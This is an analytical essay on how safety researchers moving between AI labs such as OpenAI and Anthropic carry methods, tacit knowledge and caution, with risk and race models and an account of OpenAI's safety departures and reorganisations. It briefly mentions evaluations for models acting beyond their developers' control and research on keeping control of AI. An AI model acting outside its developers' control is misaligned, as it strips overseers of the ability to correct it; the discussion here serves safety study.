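# How staff moves between AI labs spread safety practices and safety culture

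## What safety staff carry when they change labs

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on how people could keep control of future, more powerful AI systems. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined a rival, Anthropic, in a role that Lazzaro (2024) described in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* as almost identical. It is not obvious which parts of his experience were useful to Anthropic, or whether his move made the industry as a whole safer.

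AI labs are the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. They constantly hire from one another. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) maps a network linking about 60 prominent people to around 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre as both the source and the destination of more moves than any other. Fletcher and Vu Khan treat these moves as a way of transferring knowledge, and they think people bring "ethical practice" with them as well as technical expertise. A careful researcher who joins a less careful lab might therefore make it more careful. However, careful researchers may mostly join labs that are already careful, and anyone who moves may also bring knowledge of how to build stronger models.

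### The work that safety staff do

Alignment research tries to make models reliably do what people want. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, lists methods and datasets for training Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest, along with tests of whether they stay that way in a broad range of situations. Much of the difficulty lies in tasks that people cannot easily check. Leike's new team took up scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work they cannot judge unaided), weak-to-strong generalisation (training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements, in the hope that it outperforms the weaker one) and automated alignment research, in which AI systems do part of the research.

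Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, manipulating people, speeding up AI research, or acting on its own in ways its developers cannot control. A good evaluator tries hard to elicit the ability, with better prompts, more tools and more attempts, because a thorough test may reveal an ability that a cursory one misses. The science is still new, and according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

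A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn state rules on public safety frameworks and model reports into federal ones.

### Practice and culture

Safety practices are repeatable ways of working that lower risk, such as evaluations, training methods and release reviews. Safety culture is an organisation's shared expectations about how much risk is acceptable, who may object, and what happens when they do.

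The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People then used it for some years without much agreement on its meaning. To fix that, the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". But definitions still vary. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body, lists several rival ones, including "the way we do things around here".

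In the 1991 report, the panel warned that good practices are essential but not enough if people apply them mechanically. For staff moves, this warning is probably more useful than the report's definition. The panel also predicted that everyone it addressed would reply, "But this is what we do already".

In a release review, staff gather the evaluation results and write up the risks before a lab launches a model, and a named person or committee decides whether the launch goes ahead. Another lab could copy this procedure in a couple of weeks, since a new hire can bring the template from memory and the lab only has to schedule the meeting and release a report with the model. But the review loses most of its value if the company announced the launch date a month earlier, the evaluators had the final version for only three days, or the last person who asked for a delay is no longer invited to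 meetings. The IAEA panel's test questions address conditions like these. The panel asks whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available, whether rewards depend on output alone, and what managers tell staff who are worried about the delay when a reactor's restart is postponed for safety reasons.

OpenAI may have adopted safety reporting without the culture that should accompany it. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, then quit in October 2026. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) says he complained about the culture rather than a missing rule, because the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "by its very nature,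 guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one departing employee's account, and outsiders cannot tell how often any of the 12 reports changed a launch. Still, Robinson did the reporting work himself, so he is a better witness than most on whether the culture supported it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI developers could learn from past disasters. It counts carrying out risk management procedures as an end in themselves as a hazard in its own right. In one case, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence for the 737 MAX-8, although the MAX-8 version differed in ways that nobody had explained to pilots.

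A lab might copy only the form of a safety practice because it makes the lab look responsible. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* sets out organisation theorists' view that organisations adopt structures because people widely believe a proper organisation has them. A framework and a launch report can make a lab look responsible to regulators and recruits in this way. To get past appearances, the organisational theorist Edgar Schein advised looking for places where an organisation's behaviour conflicts with the values it professes, in a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*. Such conflicts are hard to spot from outside a lab.

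### Four things a mover can carry

Safety staff who change labs can bring published methods, tacit knowledge of how to run them, norms about caution, and standing with colleagues. None of these has any effect until the new lab adds something of its own.

**Published methods** can spread without anyone changing labs. Anthropic's alignment team has a public blog, and a researcher at Meta or xAI can read a post the day it appears. That researcher's lab still has to provide the computing power and staff time to use the methods, and it may well not. OpenAI never gave Leike's team the resources it had promised, as Lazzaro notes, even though it employed some of the people who knew the methods best. Labs also do not publish everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities from a system as possibly too sensitive to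 share. If those methods reach another lab, they do so through private routes such as hiring.

**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people use but have not written down. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years studying how physicists pass it on. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he recalls scientists who tried and failed to build a new type of laser from published articles. The lead between two components had to be short, but a circuit diagram did not show this. Anyone who had visited a lab with a working laser would have built a frame to hold the parts close together.

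Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a slower case. For about 20 years a Moscow team had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the Glasgow group still could not reproduce the high values. They passed 10⁸ only in June 1999, during the Russian's second working visit. Soon afterwards a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Their leader told Collins that the main thing they had learned was patience. The Glasgow group would have been tempted to accept a number after a morning of consistent runs, whereas their visitor would keep making tiny changes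 for days.

Dangerous-capability evaluations closely parallel the sapphire experiment, in which most mistakes lower the reading, so a low number may reflect the experimenter's technique more than the crystal. Similarly, a model that scores low may lack the ability, or the evaluator's prompts and tools may not have been good enough to bring it out. Knowing when to keep trying takes judgement that methods sections leave out. A lab that hires someone for that judgement has to give them the extra days and computing power to use it, usually with a launch date approaching.

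Some of this expertise can be written down, but doing so takes considerable effort. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes several hundred hours of structured interviews with senior practitioners, conducted to turn their judgement into written criteria that an automated system can apply. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a more pessimistic case. It argues that writing tests hard enough to tell frontier models apart requires one person to have subject expertise, a feel for how AI systems fail and skill in test design, and that ten thousand weaker evaluators cannot match a hundred strong ones. This argument rests on how expertise develops, and it could date quickly if models become good at designing tests. For now, hiring someone who already has the expertise looks cheaper than trying to write it down. Hiring has worked elsewhere. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks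 through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier studies in which firms gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledge-rich employers.

**Norms about caution** are harder to transfer. Someone who changes labs may expect that anyone can hold up a launch, or that a strange evaluation result stops work until somebody explains it, but one person with that expectation achieves little. The IAEA panel divided safety culture into a framework that management sets and the response of the staff who work within it, and said that culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". If that is right, a new hire can bring the response, but the new lab's management must already have set the framework. The lab has to give that person the right to delay work, and managers have to back them when they use it. Someone hired into a post senior enough to set the framework is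 an exception, though there cannot be many such posts.

The same panel did recommend bringing in experts from outside an organisation, partly because they encourage the adoption of good practices from elsewhere. This supports the case for hiring staff from other labs, but it presupposes managers who sought outside criticism. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to a fault, and to give safety staff dedicated high-level roles, but a lab can hire a curmudgeon without doing either.

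**Personal standing** is the trust that colleagues place in someone's judgement, and it often determines whether they listen to that person's objections. The Glasgow physicists in the sapphire story also relied on this kind of trust. They came to believe the Moscow result after a few days in Russia, before they had seen anyone obtain a high reading. Their team leader told Collins that if you work with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you ...". The team went on believing the result through months of failure, even after their visitor admitted that a crystal he had left with them was worse than he had told them.

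That kind of trust comes from working side by side, so staff who change labs lose much of it and have to earn it again. The new lab can speed this up by giving them a position that colleagues have to take notice of. At Anthropic, Jan Leike was to report to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and researchers already working on scalable oversight were to report to Leike as his team formed, according to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*. Staff keep more of their reputation than of this trust when they move, and reputation attracts people. Leike said he was hiring when he announced his move. Such recruitment is one way to begin sorting, the tendency of people to join organisations whose norms already match their own.

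### The floor, the average and the price

Whether these moves are good for safety depends partly on whether they raise the safety floor, the standard of safety that the least careful lab meets. It also depends on whether the gain in safety exceeds the capability spillover, the knowledge of how to build stronger models that reaches another lab through the same moves.

A rise in the industry's average does not answer the question about the floor. Suppose three labs score 8, 6 and 2 on some scale of safety, and a researcher moves from the middle lab to the top one. With a strong team around them the researcher adds a full point there, while the middle lab loses half a point. The average goes up, from 5.3 to 5.5, and the lab at 2 is still at 2. If the danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon, or one that its developers cannot control, then a single careless lab is enough to cause the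 disaster, however careful the others have become. (If that lab is years behind in capability, its low score matters less, at least for a while.)

The example is probably close to the truth. Fletcher and Vu Khan found that safety-minded people consistently left for Anthropic or new ventures, and they conclude that safety research has been concentrating outside OpenAI, where it will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. Their network covers only well-known people, and their conclusion leaves out publication, through which methods can still reach OpenAI. Publication does not carry tacit knowledge, norms or standing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with hiring for and building a relatively strong safety culture, but still thinks it inadequate. If even the most careful lab is not careful enough, concentrating safety staff there is still useful. The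 move does not by itself raise the minimum standard across labs, though it may eventually help to if rivals copy what works or a law requires them to.

The drawback is that people who bring safety knowledge to a new lab also bring knowledge of how to make models more capable. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its approach to safety. One of them, Kaplan, had begun his work on scaling laws (the regular way in which models improve with more data and computing power) at OpenAI, and it became the basis of Anthropic's own strategy for building larger models. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, the new company then sped up the race its founders had partly hoped to moderate. Safety methods are also often dual-purpose. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Leike had worked on at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI, makes the model better behaved and also a far better product.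 Researchers have begun to measure the commercial effects of staff moves. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) examines how much productivity firms gain when they hire AI staff from other firms, and reports that people from "flat and lean" organisations bring the most with them. There seems to be no equivalent measurement for safety.

The two kinds of knowledge also need different support from the new lab. Any lab will gladly give a new hire the computing power to build a stronger model. Fewer will give them the authority to delay one, and the least careful lab, which sets the floor for safety, is presumably the least willing. A mover's capability knowledge will therefore probably take effect quickly at that lab, and their caution slowly or never, unless management hired them for it.

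## Models of when a move lowers total risk

Suppose that lab *i* causes a disaster over some period, perhaps the next ten years, with probability pᵢ, and that a disaster at one lab makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the period only if every lab avoids disaster, so the chances of avoiding it multiply:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The numbers in this example are all invented, since nobody knows the real values. Three labs have risks of 2%, 5% and 10%, which gives a total risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 16.2%. An experienced safety researcher then moves from one of these labs to another. The lab they join cuts its risk by a fifth with their help. The lab they leave keeps its written procedures and most of its team, so its risk rises by only a tenth.

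| Move | Origin lab's new risk | Destination lab's new risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | – | – | 16.2% |
| From the 5% lab to the 2% lab | 5.5% | 1.6% | 16.3% |
| From the 2% lab to the 10% lab | 2.2% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| From the 10% lab to the 2% lab | 11.0% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

The move from the 5% lab to the 2% lab slightly raises total risk, because it cuts the 2% lab's risk by a fifth (0.4 percentage points) but raises the 5% lab's risk by a tenth (0.5 points). The move from the 2% lab to the 10% lab lowers total risk by 1.8 points, almost as much as making the 2% lab perfectly safe would.

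### Which assumptions drive the result

When risks are small, a move lowers total risk if the mover removes more risk at the destination than their departure adds at the origin. Each amount is the lab's risk multiplied by the share removed or added. If the mover removes a fifth of the destination's risk and their departure adds a tenth to the origin's, the destination must be at least about half as risky as the origin for the move to help. A move from the 5% lab to the 2% lab narrowly fails this test because the 2% lab is only two-fifths as risky.

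The effect of a move depends largely on whether the origin lab can replace the person. If it hires someone equally good and its risk doesn't change, every move lowers total risk, and the move from the 5% lab to the 2% lab brings the total to 15.9%. But if the replacement comes from another lab, that lab now has a gap to fill, and eventually someone new to the field has to fill it.

The model's results depend most on the assumption that a researcher removes a fixed *share* of a lab's risk. If they instead took one percentage point off the risk of any lab they joined and added half a point to the risk of the lab they left, the choice of destination would barely matter. Moving from the 5% lab to the 2% lab would leave a total risk of 15.8%, and moving from the 2% lab to the 10% lab would leave 15.7%. A fixed share seems more realistic for practices such as evaluations, which catch more problems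 where there are more to catch. It probably overstates the effect of norms about caution, which a careless lab may ignore.

If the mover brought only caution, this would hardly matter. Someone going from the 2% lab to the 10% lab would have to cut the new lab's risk by just under 2%, rather than 20%, to keep total risk the same. Capability spillover makes it much harder for the move to lower total risk. A 20% cut brings the 10% lab down to 8%, but the gain disappears if the hire's capability knowledge raises that to 9.8%, an increase of about 23%. If the lab mostly ignores the hire's advice, so that their caution cuts its risk by only 5%, an increase of about 3% is enough to cancel the benefit. Estimating how much capability knowledge safety staff carry requires evidence that this calculation can't provide.

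The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because labs use similar methods and the same blind spot could affect several of them. In the extreme case, any flaw that causes a disaster at a careful lab would also cause one at the less careful labs, and total risk would equal the highest single figure, 10%. Moving safety staff to the 2% lab would then not lower total risk, while one arrival at the 10% lab would lower it to 8%. Shared blind spots therefore strengthen the case for improving safety at the least careful labs.

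A lab's risk depends on how capable its models are as well as how careless it is, so the 2% lab in this example might be a reckless lab with weak models, and the 10% lab might be a conscientious one at the frontier.

### When the most careful people leave first

Safety staff choose where they work, so they don't necessarily go where they would lower total risk the most. A cautious researcher has good reasons to prefer a cautious employer, such as colleagues who take the work seriously and enough computing power to do it. This preference favours the worst move in the table, from the 10% lab to the 2% lab. If three people make that move one after another, with the same proportional effects each time, total risk rises from 16.2% to 18.5%, because the increases in risk at the 10% lab compound and the 2% lab had only two percentage points of risk to remove.

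Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the third departure does no more harm than the first. The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to doubt that in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press it to improve (voice). Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the railways could tolerate losing them. State schools can decline in the same way when private ones are available, because the parents who would have fought hardest for better teaching are the ones who care most about quality and take their children out first.

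A lab in this position loses its best critics early. The safety staff who remain may be competent, but on average they minded least about whatever drove the others out. Management may even welcome having less criticism. Autocratic rulers have long let dissidents emigrate, or forced them to, for much the same reason.

Hirschman thought exit could sometimes be useful. Firms that lose customers usually try to find out why, and even the threat of leaving can make managers listen to a complaint they would otherwise ignore. A safety researcher with an offer from a rival may well get more computing power than one without. But the threat works only while the researcher is still there, and only if managers want to keep them. Managers who see their safety team as a source of delay will mind losing its members less than losing their best engineers.

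In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first sign of decline, so speaking up has time to work. Critics pointed out that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions. People can stay and say nothing, in which case the lab keeps them but doesn't hear their criticism. They can also leave and criticize the lab publicly, as Jan Leike did, but then they can no longer read its evaluation results or object in the meeting where managers decide on a launch.

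In most of Hirschman's examples, people can escape a problem by leaving, as when a railway's customers switch to trucks. But a researcher who leaves a careless AI lab is still exposed to the consequences of a disaster there. Careful people therefore have a stronger reason to stay and argue than the railway's customers had, as long as someone at the lab will listen.

Departures can also change the people who stay. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to a way of cooling a cloud of atoms. Physicists hold the atoms in a trap that an atom of average energy can't quite escape. Occasionally a collision gives one atom enough energy to get out. Because that atom has more energy than average, its escape lowers the average energy of the rest.

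Yudkowsky's human example was a group that expected a flying saucer to arrive. When it didn't, one member walked out immediately. Yudkowsky suspected that the first people to leave such groups are relative sceptics who had been restraining the others. After they leave, the argument is between the fanatics and the slightly less fanatical, and the group settles somewhere between them. Undecided members now hear only one side, and someone else becomes the odd one out and may leave next.

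If the most cautious people left a lab, someone who had seemed moderately cautious would become the most cautious person there. Requests that once looked ordinary, such as another week of testing, would start to look extreme. In Hirschman's account, an organization loses the objections of the critics who leave, and in Yudkowsky's, the standard by which everyone else judges objections also shifts. If both are right, each departure from the 10% lab does more damage than the one before.

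The evidence for evaporative cooling is thin. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* relies on anecdotes, including a split among Ayn Rand's followers and a mailing list that moved left after its libertarians quit. It also tries to explain why groups become more fervent after a prophecy fails, but they may not usually do so. Vaughan Bell reported in *Slate* in 2011 that follow-up studies found no burst of recruitment after failed prophecies, and that most groups adjusted their beliefs only slightly. Labs also keep hiring, whereas a cult whose prophecy has just failed presumably struggles to recruit. The people a fast-growing lab hires each year may shape its culture more than the few who resign.

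### Races in which only the winner's safety counts

The analysis so far treats each lab's risk as unaffected by what its rivals do, but competition could undo a safety gain or multiply it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, whatever levels the other teams chose.

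How much safety a team will give up depends on its enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that shaves a little off its safety gains a chance of winning worth *se*/μ for each unit it gives up. The price is extra danger if it wins, which it does one time in *n*. The two balance when

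*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at total safety, if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

Someone who joins from a rival knows roughly how far along that rival is, and in this model that knowledge is dangerous. In the two-team race with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if each knows its own, whether or not it also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the level of enmity. Capability spillover from the leader to the runner-up would therefore make the leader less safe. At maximum enmity, cutting a lead of 0.4 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from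 60% to 70%.

The finding about information may not be robust. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which rivals who learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and slash safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in this model, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A mover's news about a rival could therefore raise or lower risk.

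The Armstrong model leaves out safety methods and assumes every team already knows how to be safe and decides how much speed to give up for it. But it is easy to add a method that makes precautions slow a team down less. If they slow every team half as much, the teams rank as though μ had doubled. In the five-team race the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%, and in the two-team race it falls from 50% to zero. These reductions require every team to have the method, so they support spreading safety practices that take little time. A mover who shows a lab how to run the same evaluation in three days instead of ten may do more good than one who asks it to wait.

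The model also differs from the total-risk formula on where that mover should go. If only the winner's safety counts, safety staff should join whichever lab is likely to win and can ignore a careless lab at the back of the field. This assumption is the model's worst fit to AI labs, because several labs sell powerful AI systems at the same time and replace them every few months, and a system from the fourth-placed lab could still help someone make a weapon. Safety work also doesn't always slow a lab down, since some safety methods improve the product. The race to a single decisive AI that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind may still happen, but there is a lot of risk before anyone wins it.

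### When better safety knowledge makes competitors bolder

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, models a race in which the players can learn. Two states try to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can manage carries the highest risk of disaster. Deploying a version one level lower is safer, because the state understands it better, but less likely to win. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

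In this model, a safety improvement makes any given deployment less dangerous, but it also makes the most powerful version more tempting to states that would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation. It is similar to drivers with better brakes driving faster.

Their low-enmity example sets *e* at 0.3, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level per period, and holding back by one level leaves a 5% risk of disaster per deployment. Solving the model with these values gives the following results.

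| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait. If they draw level, both deploy a weaker version. | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy their most powerful version. | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once. | 17.1% |
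| 8% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once. | 8.6% |

In Stafford and colleagues' model, researchers who cut the risk of a deployment from 21% to 16% would greatly increase total risk. They would have to cut deployment risk below about 9% to bring total risk back to what it was when deployment risk was 18%. These are best-case figures, because where the model allows several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues used the one with the lowest risk.

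Whether better safety knowledge lowers risk thus depends on what competitors are already doing. If they deploy their most powerful systems regardless, safety improvements can't make them less restrained, so every improvement lowers risk. This is more likely when enmity is high. When enmity is low and competitors are holding something back, a small improvement can backfire, and only a large one is sure to help. Frontier labs release strong models every few months, which looks more like the first situation, so risk compensation is probably a weak argument against sharing ordinary safety practices among them. The argument is stronger for anything the labs still hold back. If a lab has kept a model with dangerous cyber skills off the market, a hire who brings a partly effective safeguard might persuade the lab to release it.

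Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. A researcher who changes jobs can't control the timing in this way, because they bring whatever they know on the day they start, including unfinished work.

A lab that hires a rival's staff also gets some of the rival's technical discoveries without promising anything. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied pacts that do require a promise. A laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

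Capability knowledge has a less straightforward effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed* than in the Armstrong model. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give up, which leaves the race fairly safe. If it gains enough knowledge to have a chance, and badly wants to win, it may gamble on technology it barely understands, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. If the laggard catches up completely, the danger can fall again, because the laggard can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. A hire who brings capability knowledge to a lab that is far behind and desperate to win might therefore raise the risk, while one who brings it to a lab that is nearly level might lower it. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as advice to help laggards. They would prefer to reduce enmity, because doing so never raises risk in their model.

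Norms about caution also affect risk through enmity, although neither paper discusses them. In both models, enmity (*e*) is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. If managers at every lab came to see a disaster as twice as bad, and losing as no worse than before, they would behave exactly as if enmity had halved. A better safeguard can backfire because it lets a lab take a bigger gamble at the same risk, but a mover who makes managers more cautious can't backfire in this way, because those managers want a smaller gamble. On this reasoning, safety culture is more valuable for a mover to bring than safety methods, though it is also harder to transfer.

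A model of states racing for weapons applies only loosely to labs selling software. A lab that loses one launch can try again within months, and customers or regulators may punish a reckless release in ways that no one can punish a great power. Stafford and colleagues tested some of their simplifications and found broadly similar results with more than two racers, with disasters that hurt only the state responsible, and with no perfectly safe level of knowledge. But in their model each side learns at a fixed rate, and neither learns from the other. A lab that hires from the leader catches up partly by using the leader's knowledge, and may slow the leader down by taking the person who had it.

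## Counts of who moved and what the labs they left lost

Whether a move lowers total risk depends heavily on how much the person's old lab loses, but labs don't publish records of who works on safety or where those people go next. The available numbers come from a former employee, a board member's testimony, a newspaper columnist, a venture capital firm and a forum discussion. Most concern OpenAI, whose safety staff have left more publicly than those of any other lab.

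### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI here means future systems that could do most economically valuable work on their own. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate and named eight people who had left: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Their departures followed those of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led what OpenAI called its superalignment team.

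This is one man's recollection, but the number of departures named in published reports nearly matches it. Goldman's eight, plus Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself, make 11. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) adds William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left earlier that year. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. That makes 13 of the 14 departures, if Kokotajlo's starting figure included them all.

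At least two of the 13, Leike and Schulman, joined Anthropic. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, Schulman left after about six months for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, also went to Thinking Machines. Sutskever started a company. Goldman gives no destination for the other seven people on her list. Leike was recruiting for his new team at Anthropic while they were leaving, so the true number who joined Anthropic is probably higher than two.

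Kokotajlo's figure also covers only staff who worked on long-term safety, not those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. He said that some superalignment staff had stayed and moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety, and she quotes no competing figure from the company. But Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who were thinking about AGI, so the loss may not have been limited to long-term safety.

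The example in the previous section assumed that one person leaves and most of the team stays, which is different from losing nearly half of a group within months. Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up", and he warned those who remained about groupthink, which fits the worry that each exit weakens the people who stay.

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included five staff members, besides the chief executive and other directors. According to Obsolete, within a year only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still held the same or similar jobs. The other three had led alignment, safety systems and preparedness (testing for catastrophic risks). Two had left the company, and OpenAI had given the third a different job.

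### Reorganisations and OpenAI's reasons for them

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team when its leaders left. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness team, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes his team as thinking about policies to help both OpenAI and society at large. Other departments absorbed the team. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, later testified that other groups had taken up some of the research from both teams.

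The next team to be disbanded was OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams, and OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. No one on the team left OpenAI that month, but Achiam resigned in July.

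Johannes Heidecke's departure, a few days after Achiam's, was a bigger change. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, and he worked on both alignment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. As he left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems.

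Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for merging the safety team into the research organisation. He said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also said faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the merger was an excuse to cut safety procedures. Chen's reasons are plausible, because a safety team inside the research organisation should hear about new models sooner. The drawback is that the team's head now answers to someone who is also responsible for research.

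### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team dates from late 2023 and has had three heads. None of them gave up the post by leaving the company. OpenAI reassigned the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. The second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and became what he called an intern on a healthcare applications team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on revising the company's safety framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity. Meanwhile, OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put governance under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership was to rotate every year. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026.

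In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, and chief executive Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). OpenAI therefore filled at least one senior safety post with someone from Anthropic, which had been hiring away OpenAI's staff.

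Scandinaro ran the team for about five months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both accounts. OpenAI says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times also said that senior staff in existing teams were taking over these areas, so they mainly disagree about whether this counts as disbanding the team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

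The new arrangement could be better or worse. Specialists who sit beside the engineers may get problems fixed more easily than a central team whose warnings nobody acts on, but no single team now knows about all the safety problems.

A list of resignations would miss internal transfers like Mądry's. When he moved to reasoning research, the preparedness team lost its leader, just as it would have if he had joined a rival, but no other lab gained a safety researcher. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at the lab with any real power. In the total-risk model, an internal transfer like his can raise the lab's own risk without lowering any other lab's.

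### Robinson's exit and ordinary turnover

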